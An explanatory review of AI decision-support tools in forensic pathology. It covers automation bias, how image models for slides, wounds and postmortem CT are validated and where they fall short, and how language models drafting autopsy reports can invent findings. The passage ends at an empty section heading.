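# AI decision-support tools in forensic pathology and how to prevent overreliance on them

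## How deaths are investigated and what AI overreliance means

Forensic pathologists are doctors who examine bodies, tissue and records to establish, for legal purposes, why and how people died. Courts act on their opinions. Over the past decade, researchers have built software that does parts of this work. Some programs measure tissue on microscope slides or look for fractures and bleeding on scans; others classify gunshot wounds, draft autopsy reports or suggest a cause of death. Such a program is a decision-support tool when its output informs an expert's judgment and the expert remains responsible for the opinion. Overreliance means giving that output more weight than its accuracy in that case justifies.

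The tools enter a death investigation at different points, and how much harm a wrong output can do depends on where it enters.

### From referral to death certificate

Most deaths never reach a forensic pathologist, because a treating doctor can certify them. *Let's Talk About Death* (Rippy, 2023), an overview of the US system, lists the usual grounds for referral: the death looks unnatural, the dead person has no known medical history, or the treating doctor cannot say what caused an apparently natural death.

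Suppose a woman comes home from a weekend away and finds her 58-year-old husband dead at the foot of the stairs. The police refer the death for investigation. An investigator goes to the house, photographs the stairs, and notes a loose carpet and an empty bottle. She also talks to the wife and the neighbours and asks for the man's medical records, which mention heart disease.

At the mortuary, the body may first go through a postmortem CT (computed tomography) scan, which pathologists use before or instead of opening the body. It shows fractures, bullets and bleeding inside the skull well. *Autopsy Pathology's Paradigm Shift* (Miziara and Miziara, 2026), a review of new technology in the field, lists conditions for which a scan is not enough, including inflammation of the heart muscle, early heart attacks, sepsis and poisoning. In this case, the scan shows a fractured skull and blood around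 the brain. The pathologist then examines the outside of the body and finds a bruise on the upper arm.

The next decision is whether to perform an autopsy, and many bodies don't get one. The Oklahoma medical examiner's office, in its *Annual Report 2023*, counted 5,884 bodies brought to its two sites, 1,767 cases selected for autopsy and 6,342 cases with specimens sent for toxicology. The office did not perform an autopsy when the scene, circumstances, medical history and external examination gave enough information to certify the death. A scan-reading tool that finds nothing abnormal could therefore influence whether an autopsy is done.

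If the autopsy goes ahead, the pathologist opens the head, chest and abdomen, examines the organs and keeps samples. Histology is the study of thin, stained slices of those samples under a microscope. A laboratory can also scan an entire slide into a digital file, called a whole-slide image, which image-analysis software can process. Montana, D'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *From Counting Cells to Reconstructing Death*, point out that forensic histology frequently confirms, excludes or qualifies an idea from the autopsy, but does not settle the cause of death on its own. Toxicology is the search for alcohol, drugs and poisons in blood and other specimens. The man on the stairs turns out to have narrowed heart arteries and a good deal of alcohol in his blood.

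### Cause, manner and who decides them

Certification comes last and contains two separate judgments. The cause of death is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, which here is the head injury. If the man had lived for ten days and then died of pneumonia in hospital, the head injury would still be the cause because it started the chain. Some sources use the term differently. Rippy defines the cause as what immediately led to the death, together with the sequence of events where several factors played a part. Anyone comparing a program's "cause of death" with a certificate should therefore check which link in the chain each one refers to.

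The manner of death is classified as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined, though the categories vary by country. If a man dies of a skull fracture after a fall, his death is an accident if he tripped, a homicide if somebody pushed him, and a suicide if he threw himself down. The fracture may look the same in all three cases. Investigators need other evidence to distinguish them, such as a bruise, the carpet, a bottle or what the neighbours heard, and a program that processes only the scan doesn't have that evidence.

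In the United States, the people who make these judgments vary widely in training. A coroner is an elected or appointed official who generally needs no medical knowledge. A medical examiner is usually an appointed physician, though not always a forensic pathologist, and in Wisconsin not necessarily a physician. In parts of Texas, an elected justice of the peace, who also hears traffic cases and landlord disputes, investigates deaths. Rippy counts about 2,000 death investigation offices and only 16 states that require training for coroners and other death investigators. She also writes that a board-certified forensic pathologist should determine the cause of death, but the head of the agency, or someone acting for the head, generally determines the manner, so a tool's output may pass from a pathologist who can check it to an official who is unable to do so.

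### Why the work differs from clinical diagnosis

Many algorithms that researchers now propose for forensic use began in hospitals. Miziara and Miziara warn that good results on living patients do not carry over to the dead without separate testing. The most obvious reason is that dead tissue differs from living tissue.

After death, cells digest themselves (autolysis), bacteria spread, gas forms and blood settles. Autolysis can look like necrosis, which is tissue death during life. Bands of contracted heart muscle may come from a blocked artery or from the attempt at resuscitation. Montana and colleagues put the problem into a short formula:

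X = f(L, P, T) + ε

X is the image, L the disease or injury of interest, P the changes around and after death, T the technical handling (fixing, staining, scanning) and ε the remaining noise. A program built to detect L receives only X. If the bodies with one diagnosis lay longer before autopsy, the program may detect decay, which belongs to P, instead of L and still score well on test cases from the same mortuary. Surgical specimens also vary in T, but because they come from living patients, they have not gone through the decay that dominates P in a mortuary.

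The right answer is also harder to establish. Developers score a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, which in forensic pathology is often an expert's opinion on the whole case. An autopsy can show beyond argument that a skull is broken, but getting from a finding to a cause of death takes judgment. Montana and colleagues observe that the expert who wrote "drowning" or "acute myocardial infarction" on a case may have done so after looking at the same slides that the program later receives. High agreement with such labels means that the program reproduces the expert's judgments, including the mistakes. They also give the example of an artery narrowed by 80%. Software can measure the narrowing correctly, but the measurement does not show that it caused the death, and the same applies to the narrowed arteries of the man on the stairs.

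A third difference is that forensic pathologists are less likely than hospital doctors to learn of their mistakes. A hospital doctor who misses a fracture often hears about it because the patient comes back in pain. A wrong cause of death is discovered only if a second expert reviews the case, a witness comes forward or a lawyer challenges the opinion. Otherwise, the pathologist may repeat the error for years. People usually learn when to distrust a software tool by seeing it fail, but in forensic pathology most of the failures stay hidden.

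By the time somebody raises a doubt, the family may have buried or cremated the body. Exhumation is rare; the Oklahoma office exhumed nobody in 2023. Miziara and Miziara add that dissection alters the anatomy and limits later reassessment, whereas another expert can reread a stored scan or digital slide. The worst case is therefore that a tool draws the pathologist's attention away from something they then neither scan nor sample.

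### Overreliance, automation bias and anchoring

Whether a pathologist relies too much on a tool depends on how reliable it is in the case at hand, not on its average accuracy. If a program reads 95 of 100 scans correctly in fresh bodies but 70 of 100 in decomposed ones, the trust that suits the first group is too much for the second. Overreliance also differs from error, because a pathologist who accepts an output without checking it may be right by luck, and one who checks carefully may still be wrong. Counting mistakes therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a user defers to the tool. Pathologists can also rely on a tool too little, and one who ignores a reliable measurement loses useful information.

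Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's wrong output or to miss what it did not flag. Accepting a wrong output is a commission error. Suppose a man is found dead after a fall, having lain on the floor for two warm days. A slide-reading program labels his heart muscle "acute infarction", but the pattern is actually autolysis. The pathologist accepts the label, concludes that a heart attack caused the fall, and certifies a natural death.

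An omission error is missing something the tool did not flag. Suppose a scan-reading program marks a skull fracture but not a small fracture in the neck. The skull fracture seems to explain the death, so the pathologist does not dissect the neck and records a strangling as a fall.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer a person encounters to influence their final judgment. It can happen even when a pathologist rejects the software's output. For example, a pathologist who would have put the time since death at 30 hours sees the figure 12 on the screen, thinks it too low, and settles on 20. The first answer can also come from a person, such as a police officer who says on the telephone that the man was drunk and fell. Montana and colleagues cite experimental evidence that irrelevant background information changes forensic pathologists' decisions on manner of death, so software adds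 to an existing weakness. They expect a fluent narrative or a high confidence figure to be especially risky, because it can fix the first interpretation and then steer the search towards features that agree with it. This prediction is reasonable but not yet confirmed in forensic casework, as most experiments on how far doctors defer to AI come from clinical medicine.

### Why offices want the tools

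The main reason is a shortage of forensic pathologists. According to Forensic Magazine's *Stopping the Shortage ‘Cycle’*, the National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME) counts about 750 full-time, board-certified forensic pathologists in the United States, and experts say the country needs at least 1,500. About 40 people become certified each year, so closing the gap would take almost 19 years even if nobody retired. CAP Today's *Forensic pathology’s fate matters to all* cites a National Institute of Justice report to Congress that puts the number in full-time practice at 400 to 500, against 1,200 needed. The two counts may define full-time practice differently. By either count, the United States has at most half the forensic pathologists it needs.

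Both counts are more than three years old, and newer ones are hard to find. *Increase in Forensic Pathology Workforce* (2025), from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, calls the shortage "critical" but gives no headcount. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Medical Examiner and Coroner Offices, 2018* (2021) has national data on caseloads and staff, but only for 2018. Keyes's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Launches New Census* describes a successor that will cover 2023. The causes of the shortage seem well understood. ASTHO's *Forensic Pathologist Shortages*, written for state health agencies, lists student debt, too few training programmes, lower salaries and the prospect of an excessive workload.

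Rippy cites an accreditation standard that limits this workload to 250 autopsies per pathologist a year, though some physicians get around it by working for several agencies. Houck's *A Shortage of Medical Examiners Threatens Public Safety and Health* gives a recommended range of 250 to 325 cases and notes that an office with too many can lose its accreditation. Oklahoma's 2023 autopsies would take seven pathologists a full year at 250 each.

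Staff shortages delay autopsy reports. Honolulu's autopsies have more than doubled since 2008, News From The States reported, and its deputy medical examiner's post has been vacant since 2019 despite a pay rise. Autopsy reports there take months. ABA Journal's *Shortage of forensic pathologists, coupled with COVID-19, has caused major delays* describes a criminal case in which the final report took more than two years. After reading it, the defence lawyers judged a trial too risky, and their client pleaded guilty and accepted life in prison. Blumenthal's *Streamlining the forensic autopsy* (2026) describes burnout and growing backlogs in South Africa and calls the traditional model of the autopsy unsustainable.

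Disagreement between experts is the other reason. A pathologist typically examines several fields of a slide at high magnification, and a colleague who picks other fields may count more cells or see less scarring. Software can examine the whole section and apply the same rule every time. Miziara and Miziara list lower variation between observers among the benefits they expect from AI, along with automating repetitive tasks. The benefit is real for measurement but less clear for cause and manner of death, where a program that erred would give every pathologist the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

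Staff shortages may lead an office to adopt a tool, but they also leave its pathologists little time to check the tool.

### How far the tools are in routine use

Available accounts suggest that AI has not spread far into forensic pathology. Garland, Tse and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence in forensic pathology* that AI applications made for the discipline are not widely integrated into daily practice in Australia and New Zealand. This is their opinion as specialists, and they do not give a count of users.

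Miziara and Miziara, whose literature search ran to June 2026, rated each technology on a five-step scale from experimental through proof of concept, early validation and advanced validation to established. They considered whether forensic services use it routinely, whether it has been tested at outside institutions and whether its results are reproducible. They rated postmortem CT as established and whole-slide imaging as advanced validation, but rated AI that reads either postmortem CT or tissue slides as early validation. The ratings are qualitative judgments, but the studies in their table support them. All three studies that apply AI to postmortem scans, for head injury, brain haemorrhage and hypothermia, had only internal validation. AI is no more advanced in the forensic study of the brain. *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes a systematic review as "somewhat discouraging". The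 review found 34 studies in about ten years, of which six concerned traumatic brain injury, all of them on scans.

Scanners are much more established in forensic practice than the software that reads their images. Dedouit, Ducloyer and colleagues (2025), in *The current state of forensic imaging*, call imaging an essential part of current forensic practice. Still, many offices lack the equipment this software needs. Weinstein, Keyes and colleagues (2024), in *Technology use among the nation's medical examiner and coroner offices*, analysed the 2018 US census and found that offices serving more than 250,000 people had better access to advanced imaging, case management systems and even the internet. Rippy puts the share of offices with a computerised case management system at 43%.

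Drafting software needs neither a scanner nor digital slides, so it may spread by a different route. NAME (2025) held a session on AI at its annual meeting in Louisville, with two talks on gunshot wounds and one by the medical examiner of St Johns County, Florida, on "practical experiences" with AI for writing autopsy reports. At least one county office therefore has experience with such software. We would need a survey of practising pathologists to learn how many others do, and neither the Australian and New Zealand account nor the maturity ratings can replace one.

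## Tools that measure tissue, read scans and classify wounds

How much a pathologist can trust an image tool depends on the images its developers tested it on. In forensic pathology, test sets usually contain between a few dozen and a few thousand images from one or two institutions. Developers have often removed the blurred, torn or decomposed examples that appear in ordinary casework. Many published scores are high, but they tend to measure performance on a narrower task than the one the pathologist faces.

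### How developers build an image model

Coronary arteries feed the heart muscle, and a badly narrowed one can kill. In *Development of a deep learning-based tool for coronary artery stenosis evaluation*, Pigaiani, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical procedure to build a model that measures the narrowing (stenosis) on stained cross-sections from autopsies.

A forensic pathologist first labelled 82 artery sections on screen, using a digital pen to trace three boundaries: the edge of the lumen (the channel still open to blood) and the inner and outer elastic layers of the artery wall. A second pathologist checked the tracings. The tracings serve as the model's correct answers, so any habit of the pathologist who drew them passes into the model too.

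The next step was to train the model, which is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a picture's colour values and gives each pixel four scores, one each for background, muscular layer, thickened inner layer and lumen. At first the scores are little better than guesses. The training program compares them with the tracing, computes the total error, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces it. Pigaiani and colleagues repeated this over 200 passes through the pictures. They gave extra weight to mistakes in the thin wall layers, because background covers so much of each picture that a model could otherwise score well while getting little else right. On every pass they also rotated, warped and recoloured the pictures at random, which makes them harder for the model to memorise, although they still come from the same 82 arteries.

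The finished model returns a map of the artery in four colours. Software then counts the pixels and applies a formula:

stenosis (%) = [1 − lumen area / (lumen area + inner layer area)] × 100

An artery with 1 mm² of open lumen and 3 mm² of thickened inner layer is 75% narrowed. Where the model's confidence falls below 0.65, the tool can use anatomical rules to close a broken ring in its map. It then cuts the confidence of the altered pixels by 30% and shows them on a separate map. A pathologist who reads only the percentage will not know how much of the ring the tool filled in using those rules.

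Other models produce simpler outputs. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, such as "entrance wound", with a score. A detector marks and counts objects. Developers train both on labelled pictures.

Developers then test the model on pictures not used in training. They often use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, which tends to make its results on that set look better than they should. A test set should be kept for the final evaluation. Both sets usually come from the same institution as the training pictures. External validation means testing on cases from an institution that took no part in building the tool, and few forensic tools have had it.

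### Reading slides on a screen

Software that reads slides works from digital scans, so pathologists first need to know whether a scan is as good as the glass slide. Pigaiani, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *iForensic, multicentric validation of digital whole slide images (WSI) in forensic histopathology*, tested this with six forensic pathologists from different institutes, each with experience of more than 500 autopsies. They read 100 slides under a microscope, 80 with the standard stain and 20 with special stains. After a two-week break to let their memory of the slides fade, they read the same slides on a screen. Another pathologist compared each reader's two diagnoses.

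On average, 97.8% of the diagnoses matched, with individual readers between 95% and 100%. The College of American Pathologists, whose guidelines the team followed, asks for agreement above 95%, so the lowest reader was at the threshold. The test measures whether pathologists agree with themselves, so misreading a slide the same way twice counts as a match. The test did not involve AI, but the result supports reading forensic slides on a screen and makes the digital format a less likely explanation when a slide-reading program fails.

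Few offices have taken this step. *Digital pathology in forensic science*, a systematic review, attributes the slow uptake largely to courts' need for stricter validation, an audit trail and a formal chain of custody for the files.

### Counting diatoms and glomeruli

Diatoms are microscopic algae with glassy shells. If a person breathes in water while the heart is still beating, the blood can carry diatoms to the kidneys, liver or bone marrow. Pathologists therefore dissolve organ samples in chemicals and search the residue for them, which is slow, dull work that suits a machine well.

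In *The application of artificial intelligence in forensic pathology*, a systematic review of 18 studies, Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues (2025) describe three diatom detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of small tiles cut from digital slides of the residue, and its best version counted diatoms in casework samples as well as five experienced forensic pathologists. Deng and colleagues concentrated training on the hardest examples, and their model became better at finding partly hidden diatoms. Yu and colleagues used five kinds of laboratory-grown diatom. Their model found 95 of every 100 diatoms (a recall of 0.95), and nine in ten of the objects it marked were diatoms (a precision of 0.9).

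That precision will not hold in every sample, because it depends on how many diatoms the sample contains. In a laboratory culture they are plentiful, and one false mark in ten does little harm. The kidney of someone who died on dry land should contain hardly any, so nearly every mark would be a mistake or contamination. According to Montana and colleagues, the casework test for Zhou's detector used samples from five drowning cases and did not involve an outside centre. Testing only drowned bodies cannot show how often a detector finds diatoms in people who did not drown. Even a correct count does not settle whether the person drowned, since water can also carry diatoms into a body put in a river after death.

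Counting glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filters, is a similar task with a more clearly defined target. In *A new, deep learning–based method for the analysis of autopsy kidney samples*, Vilmont, Ngatchou and colleagues (2024) trained commercial software on ten slides, chosen to cover pale and dark staining. The software first separated tissue from background, then the kidney's outer part (the cortex) from its inner part, and finally marked and measured the glomeruli in the cortex. In 86 autopsies from Geneva, it counted 67,621 glomeruli, an average of 786 per person. The team was testing whether glomerular density differed between men and women, and found no significant difference.

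The figure of 67,621 is the tool's own output and was not checked object by object, though it is often cited as a sign of how well the tool works. The detailed check covered one sample, in which one observer counted 682 glomeruli and found one false mark and no misses, while another counted 686 and found two false marks and four misses. For the remaining slides, the team looked over the marked images and judged the recognition subjectively very good. This is reassuring for clean tissue but weak evidence for an error rate. The paper lists Indica Labs, which makes the software, among its authors' affiliations.

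The kidneys were unusually healthy as well. Vilmont and colleagues excluded 1,079 of 1,165 autopsies. Their criteria ruled out people with kidney disease, diabetes, high blood pressure or certain drug use, along with bodies that were badly mutilated, moderately or severely putrefied, or had waited more than 72 hours for autopsy. These exclusions make sense in a study of normal anatomy, but they leave no results for a pathologist assessing diabetic kidney damage or examining a body found after a week.

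### Measuring coronary narrowing

The most quoted result in the field, an average error of 1.01 percentage points, comes from testing the coronary tool on seven artery sections. Pigaiani and colleagues also tested the model on another 14 sections, where the average error was 3.22 points. They called these 14 the validation set, but they had tuned the model on a split of the 82 training sections instead. The average error across all 21 sections is about 2.5 points.

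Errors on individual sections can be larger than the average suggests. Based on the 14 sections, 95% of the tool's measurements would be expected to fall between 9.0 points below and 6.3 points above the pathologist's tracing. This matters because guidelines on sudden cardiac death treat a narrowing of 75% or more as potentially enough to support a highly probable coronary cause, particularly when no other cause is found. If the tool gives 72%, the traced value could plausibly be between 66% and 81%, so it could fall on either side of that threshold.

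Three senior forensic pathologists who estimated the same seven sections by eye did worse, with average errors of 16.1, 8.2 and 4.8 points. Their estimates for one section differed by as much as 30 points. The case for a measuring tool is strong here, perhaps stronger than anywhere else in forensic histology. The comparison favours the tool a little, because the three had to judge without measuring instruments. The reference values came from another pathologist, who traced the outlines and let the viewing software compute the areas. An office could do that today without AI. The model removes the need for tracing and takes about 28 seconds per section.

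Borderline arteries are difficult for other methods too. In *Application of Digital Analysis for Assessment of Coronary Sub-Occlusions in Autopsy Pathology*, D'Abbronzo, Franco and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of assessing coronary narrowing and found an agreement index of 0.923 across all arteries, where 1 is perfect. Between 65% and 75% narrowing, the index fell to 0.516, partly because indices of this kind fall whenever the values lie close together. Widely spread values raise a correlation, so the coronary model's 0.998 correlation with the traced values is less impressive than it looks, since almost any sensible method will correctly order two arteries when one is 6% blocked and the other 94%.

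Two pathologists also selected the material, choosing 103 good sections out of 234 and rejecting those with dust, air bubbles or scanner faults. Pigaiani and colleagues warn that folds, tears and autolysis could make the tool less accurate, and they call for external validation across institutions, scanners and stains. Even a perfect measurement of the slide will miss the worst narrowing if it lies in a stretch of artery that the pathologist didn't sample.

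### Classifying heart muscle and stains

Classification depends more on judgment than measurement does, since somebody can check a measurement with a ruler. Montana and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Garland's group that sorted 150 pictures of heart muscle, 50 of each type, into normal, recent infarction (tissue death from a blocked blood supply) and old infarction. It was right more than 95% of the time.

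Someone had selected those pictures because they showed the intended features. In a case, the pathologist has a whole slide, most of it uninformative, and must first find the suspicious area. None of the three categories covers heart muscle that has only decayed, so a model limited to these labels must give it one that doesn't fit. Pigaiani and colleagues also note that the earliest changes in the muscle may become visible only about 4 to 12 hours after the blood supply fails. If someone dies within the first hour, the slide therefore shows no changes to classify, yet these are the deaths in which a pathologist would most like help.

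Immunostains use antibodies to colour a chosen protein, usually brown. In forensic work they can help to show whether a wound happened before death. Pathologists grade them by the share of cells that are stained: none, 1–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or more than 75%. In *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Evaluation of IHC in Forensic Pathology*, Sessa, Ragusa and colleagues (2025) tried this grading with ChatGPT-4V, a general-purpose chatbot that accepts pictures. They could not retrain it, so they uploaded 150 graded images, told it each grade, asked for its opinion and corrected it when it disagreed. It was almost never wrong during this phase, but this is little evidence of its accuracy because it had already been told the grades.

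The model was tested on 75 new images, 15 per grade, and graded 61 correctly (81.3%). It did best on images with no staining and on the second-highest grade, with 14 of 15 right in each. It did worse on the 1–25% group, with 11 right, and the 26–50% group, with 10. Eight of its 14 errors were off by two grades or more.

The model also tended to overstate staining. It put 19 images in the highest grade, but only 12 belonged there, as calculated from the precision figures that Sessa and colleagues report. If staining is used to judge whether a wound shows a living body's reaction, overstating it could make a wound inflicted after death look like one inflicted before.

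The model was much better at telling stained from unstained images, recognising 98.3% of the stained ones and 93.3% of the unstained ones. Sessa and colleagues conclude that AI should be limited to this task. That conclusion is reasonable, but only 15 images were unstained, all 225 came from one institution, and two pathologists had confirmed that every image was clear. The result also applies only to one version of a commercial product, which the company can replace without asking its forensic users.

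In virtual staining, a model takes an image of unstained tissue and generates an image of how the tissue would look with the standard stain. Montana and colleagues describe a system trained on more than 16,000 pairs of lung tissue images from eight bodies and tested blind on ten others, with no outside centre involved. The method might help with tissue that no longer stains well, or save laboratory time. But a cell nucleus in a virtual stain is the model's prediction that a nucleus is there. Montana and colleagues argue that such a feature has no evidentiary standing until someone verifies it against the original image or a conventional stain. An office that uses the method therefore has to keep the source image, and should keep some of the tissue too.

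### Gunshot and other wounds

Telling an entrance wound from an exit wound can show whether someone was shot from the front or from behind. Atherton, Aguilera and Bodduluri, writing in the National Association of Medical Examiners' *Abstracts of the 59th Annual Meeting* (2025), collected 1,897 photographs from the medical examiner's office in Jefferson County, Alabama, 1,265 of entrance wounds and 632 of exit wounds. They cropped each photograph to the wound, trained a small model that could run on a phone on 80% of them, and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy was 0.89.

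Two thirds of the photographs show entrance wounds, so a program that always answered "entrance" would be right 66.7% of the time. On the roughly 380 photographs held back for testing, it would make about 126 mistakes, compared with about 42 for the model. The model does better than this program, but by less than its 89% accuracy suggests. Another reported measure does not depend on the proportion of entrance wounds. Given one entrance wound and one exit wound chosen at random, the model gives the entrance wound the higher entrance score about 91% of the time.

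A more serious limitation is that the team excluded photographs of wounds with signs of close-range fire, wounds in badly decomposed bodies and wounds partly hidden by objects. They also write that most gunshot wounds are easy to tell apart and that only a minority of atypical ones are difficult. The overall accuracy of 0.89 doesn't show how the model did on that minority, because it could have classified nearly all the easy wounds correctly and done little better than chance on the rest. The team also didn't describe a final test set or a rule to keep all photographs of one body on the same side of the data split. If photographs of two wounds from one person, with the same skin and lighting, end up on opposite sides, the score will be too high.

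Results from other published models suggest how large these effects are. Orsini and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues' model, also for entrance and exit wounds, reached 92.6% accuracy on its validation pictures and 88.0% on a separate test set. The Jefferson County figure comes from validation pictures, so a similar fall would put it near 84%. (Orsini and colleagues give the total as 2,418 images but the two wound types as 2,028 and 1,314, which add up to 3,342, so one cannot compute what always guessing the same type would have scored.) Oura and colleagues' model classified shooting distance with 98% accuracy and made only one error, on a distant shot. It was tested on only some of the team's 204 pictures, since the rest were used for training and validation. All the pictures show piglet carcasses shot with a single type of pistol. In casework the weapon and ammunition vary, and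 clothing may catch the soot.

In another abstract from the National Association of Medical Examiners meeting, Schmidt, Wilson and Cheng consider the published accuracy good but the datasets too few to call machine learning a valuable adjunct for gunshot wounds. The problems they list include blur, poor exposure, camera angle, protruding tissue, and stab wounds that resemble exits. A model that can only label wounds as entrances or exits will give a stab wound one of those labels. They also note that pathologists disagree with one another about gunshot wounds, which affects both the training labels and the answers used to test the model. They suggest two modest uses, quality assurance and challenging the description of an injury in a report, both of which would bring in the model after a pathologist has committed to an opinion.

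Models that must find the wound as well as name it do much worse. Zimmerman and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Orsini and colleagues' review, trained several models to outline seven kinds of wound in forensic photographs. The best model labelled 69.4% of pixels correctly on average, but its outlines overlapped poorly with the true ones, sharing 48.6% of the area the two covered together. For stab wounds, 93% of pixels were labelled correctly. The models mistook grazes and bruises under the skin, which have vague edges, for background in 31% of cases. The man at the foot of the stairs had a bruise on his upper arm, which may be the only physical sign that somebody grabbed him. A pathologist who searched only where such a model had drawn an outline could easily miss it.

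### Postmortem CT

Software that reads postmortem scans has been tested far less than the scanning itself. Orsini and colleagues describe three studies of such software, on head injury, brain haemorrhage and hypothermia.

Garland and colleagues used 50 head scans, half from people with fatal head injuries and half from controls, and their models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 92.5%. Guessing would give about 50% because the groups were equal in size, and with so few scans, a handful of cases can change the accuracy by ten percentage points. The models had difficulty recognising blood on the surface of the brain and distinguishing congested vessels from injury. Blood settles in the vessels after death, so a program can mistake this ordinary change for trauma.

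Zirn and colleagues compared eight methods on 81 scans, of which 36 showed fatal brain haemorrhages confirmed by autopsy. They split the cases into five parts and tested on each in turn, and the best model reached an accuracy of 0.94. That figure is somewhat too high because they selected the best model on the same 81 cases used to measure its accuracy. Haemorrhages large enough to kill are also the easiest to detect. Detecting blood in the skull doesn't establish why it is there, and in the case of the man on the stairs, the bleeding could have caused the fall or resulted from it.

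Fatal hypothermia is harder to detect because it leaves few clear signs at autopsy. Zeng and colleagues' system recognised 94.8% of hypothermia deaths and correctly ruled out hypothermia in 74.1% of the others, which Orsini and colleagues describe as comparable to human experts. If an office scanned 1,000 bodies, including 20 hypothermia deaths, the system would flag about 19 of those 20 and about 254 of the other 980, so roughly one flag in 14 would be correct. At that rate, a flag could prompt a pathologist to consider hypothermia but could not support the diagnosis.

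Software that hospitals already use to detect bleeding or fractures could also be applied to scans of the dead. Its developers can draw on far larger collections of scans, but these all come from living patients, and Miziara and Miziara insist that the software still needs testing on the dead. Garland's result with congested vessels suggests that a hospital program might make mistakes when blood stopped moving hours before the scan, since its training data would include few such cases. Fracture detection, which Miziara and Miziara also list among the promising uses, may transfer more easily because bone changes little in the first days after death, though this is a guess until it is tested.

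### Time since death

The postmortem interval is the time between death and the examination of the body. Police use it to check alibis, but the usual signs, such as cooling and stiffness, give wide ranges that depend on temperature, clothing and build. Bugelli, Calabrò and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 studies that used machine learning to estimate the interval. Twenty-nine used bacteria that multiply on and in the body, 11 used small molecules or proteins in blood and tissue, and 11 used images. The rest relied mainly on insects, environmental records or spectroscopy, which measures how tissue absorbs light.

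Most of the studies used animals, particularly rodents and pigs, and most tested the model only on data from the same experiment. Those that tested it on outside data generally reported lower accuracy. Few compared the model with body cooling or other conventional methods, so it is often impossible to tell whether it improves on them.

Estimates of time since death have been less accurate in the human studies than in the best animal studies. Magnusson and colleagues analysed blood from more than 4,800 dead people, and their estimates were off by about 1.45 days on average. Chen and colleagues used bacteria from 88 swabs of the mouth and nose, with average errors between 2.2 and 5.1 days. An error of two days would be quite acceptable for a body found after three weeks. But the wife of the man on the stairs was away for only a weekend, and an estimate that may be off by a day and a half cannot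 establish whether he died before or after she left.

Scans have so far been no better for estimating time since death. Klontzas and colleagues used texture measurements from postmortem CT to separate deaths less than 12 hours old from older ones. Given one random body from each group, the model ranked the pair correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ivanov and colleagues trained a model on scans of 123 bodies to sort them into intervals of time since death, and Bugelli and colleagues call its performance promising.

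The most striking slide-based result comes from An and colleagues, who used tissue from several organs to assign each case to one of four time ranges. Montana and colleagues report that the method was 93.75% accurate, and 87.5% accurate on a set that An and colleagues describe as external. That set consisted of four Bama minipigs. Even a correct answer gives only a range, and the actual time since death could fall anywhere within it. The study is a reasonable basis for trying the method on human tissue, but courts should not hear a time of death based on it.

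### The evidence for each task

The table gives the best available result for each task. "None" in the third column means that the studies and reviews above report no test of the tool by an institution outside the development project.

| Task | Best evidence | External validation | What the output cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading slides on a screen | 97.8% agreement with own microscope reading; six readers, 100 slides (iForensic) | Readers from several institutes; no AI involved | That the diagnosis is correct, or that software can make it |
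| Counting diatoms | Matched five pathologists on casework samples from five drowning cases (Orsini and colleagues; Montana and colleagues) | None | That the person drowned |
| Counting glomeruli | At most two false marks and four misses in one closely checked sample (Vilmont and colleagues) | None | That kidney disease was present or contributed to death |
| Measuring coronary narrowing | Average error 3.22 points on 14 sections, 1.01 on seven (Pigaiani and colleagues) | None | That the narrowing caused the death |
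| Classifying heart muscle | Over 95% on 150 selected pictures (Montana and colleagues) | None | That an infarction was fatal, or that none occurred |
| Grading immunostains | 61 of 75 correct; weakest at 26–50% staining (Sessa and colleagues) | None | That a wound happened before death |
| Virtual staining | Blind test on lung tissue from ten bodies (Montana and colleagues) | None | That a generated feature exists in the tissue |
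| Entrance or exit wound | 88.0% on a separate test set (Cheng); 89% on validation pictures (Jefferson County) | None | Direction of fire in an atypical, close-range or decomposed wound |
| Shooting distance | 98% on part of a set of 204 piglet pictures (Orsini and colleagues) | None; no human cases | Distance in a human case |
| Head injury or brain haemorrhage on CT | 70–92.5% on 50 scans; 94% on 81 scans (Orsini and colleagues) | None | Why the person bled, or that an autopsy is unnecessary |
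| Hypothermia on CT | Found 94.8% of cases, cleared 74.1% of others (Orsini and colleagues) | None | That the person died of cold |
| Time since death | Average error 1.45 days in over 4,800 people, from blood (Bugelli and colleagues) | In a minority of the 64 studies | An hour of death, or an alibi that depends on one |

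## Tools that draft reports and suggest causes of death

Image tools return a label, an outline or a number that a pathologist can compare with the image. Language models produce text instead, and can turn dictation into an autopsy report, copy drug levels from a laboratory file, summarize a hospital record or suggest a cause of death. They can also write a fluent description of a finding that nobody observed.

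### How a language model produces a finding

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing by hiding the next word (or fragment of a word) and adjusting the model's numbers so that the hidden word gets a higher probability. In use, the program treats the instructions and the case notes as the beginning of a text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the report is finished.

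Suppose a draft has reached the words "The hyoid bone is". The hyoid is a small bone in the neck that strangling can break. In most autopsy reports it is intact, so the model might give "intact" a probability of 90% and "fractured" 3%. If the pathologist dictated that the bone was broken, those words are part of the input and raise the probability of "fractured". If the pathologist said nothing about the neck, the sentence will probably still end in "intact", because few reports contain the words "not examined" at that point and no step in the procedure compares the sentence with the body.

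Researchers call this kind of output a hallucination. Developers can make it rarer with further training or by instructing the model to use only the facts in the notes, but neither method adds a step that checks the output.

The harm a hallucination does depends on the task. In transcription, the program turns speech into text and sorts it under headings, and the pathologist who spoke may well recognise a wrong sentence. In extraction, it copies specific facts from a document that anyone can reopen. A summary is harder to check because a reader has to go through the whole file to notice what is missing. When the program proposes a cause or manner of death, no document contains the answer, so checking it requires another expert judgment. One product may do all four tasks on the same screen.

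### Dictation and toxicology reports

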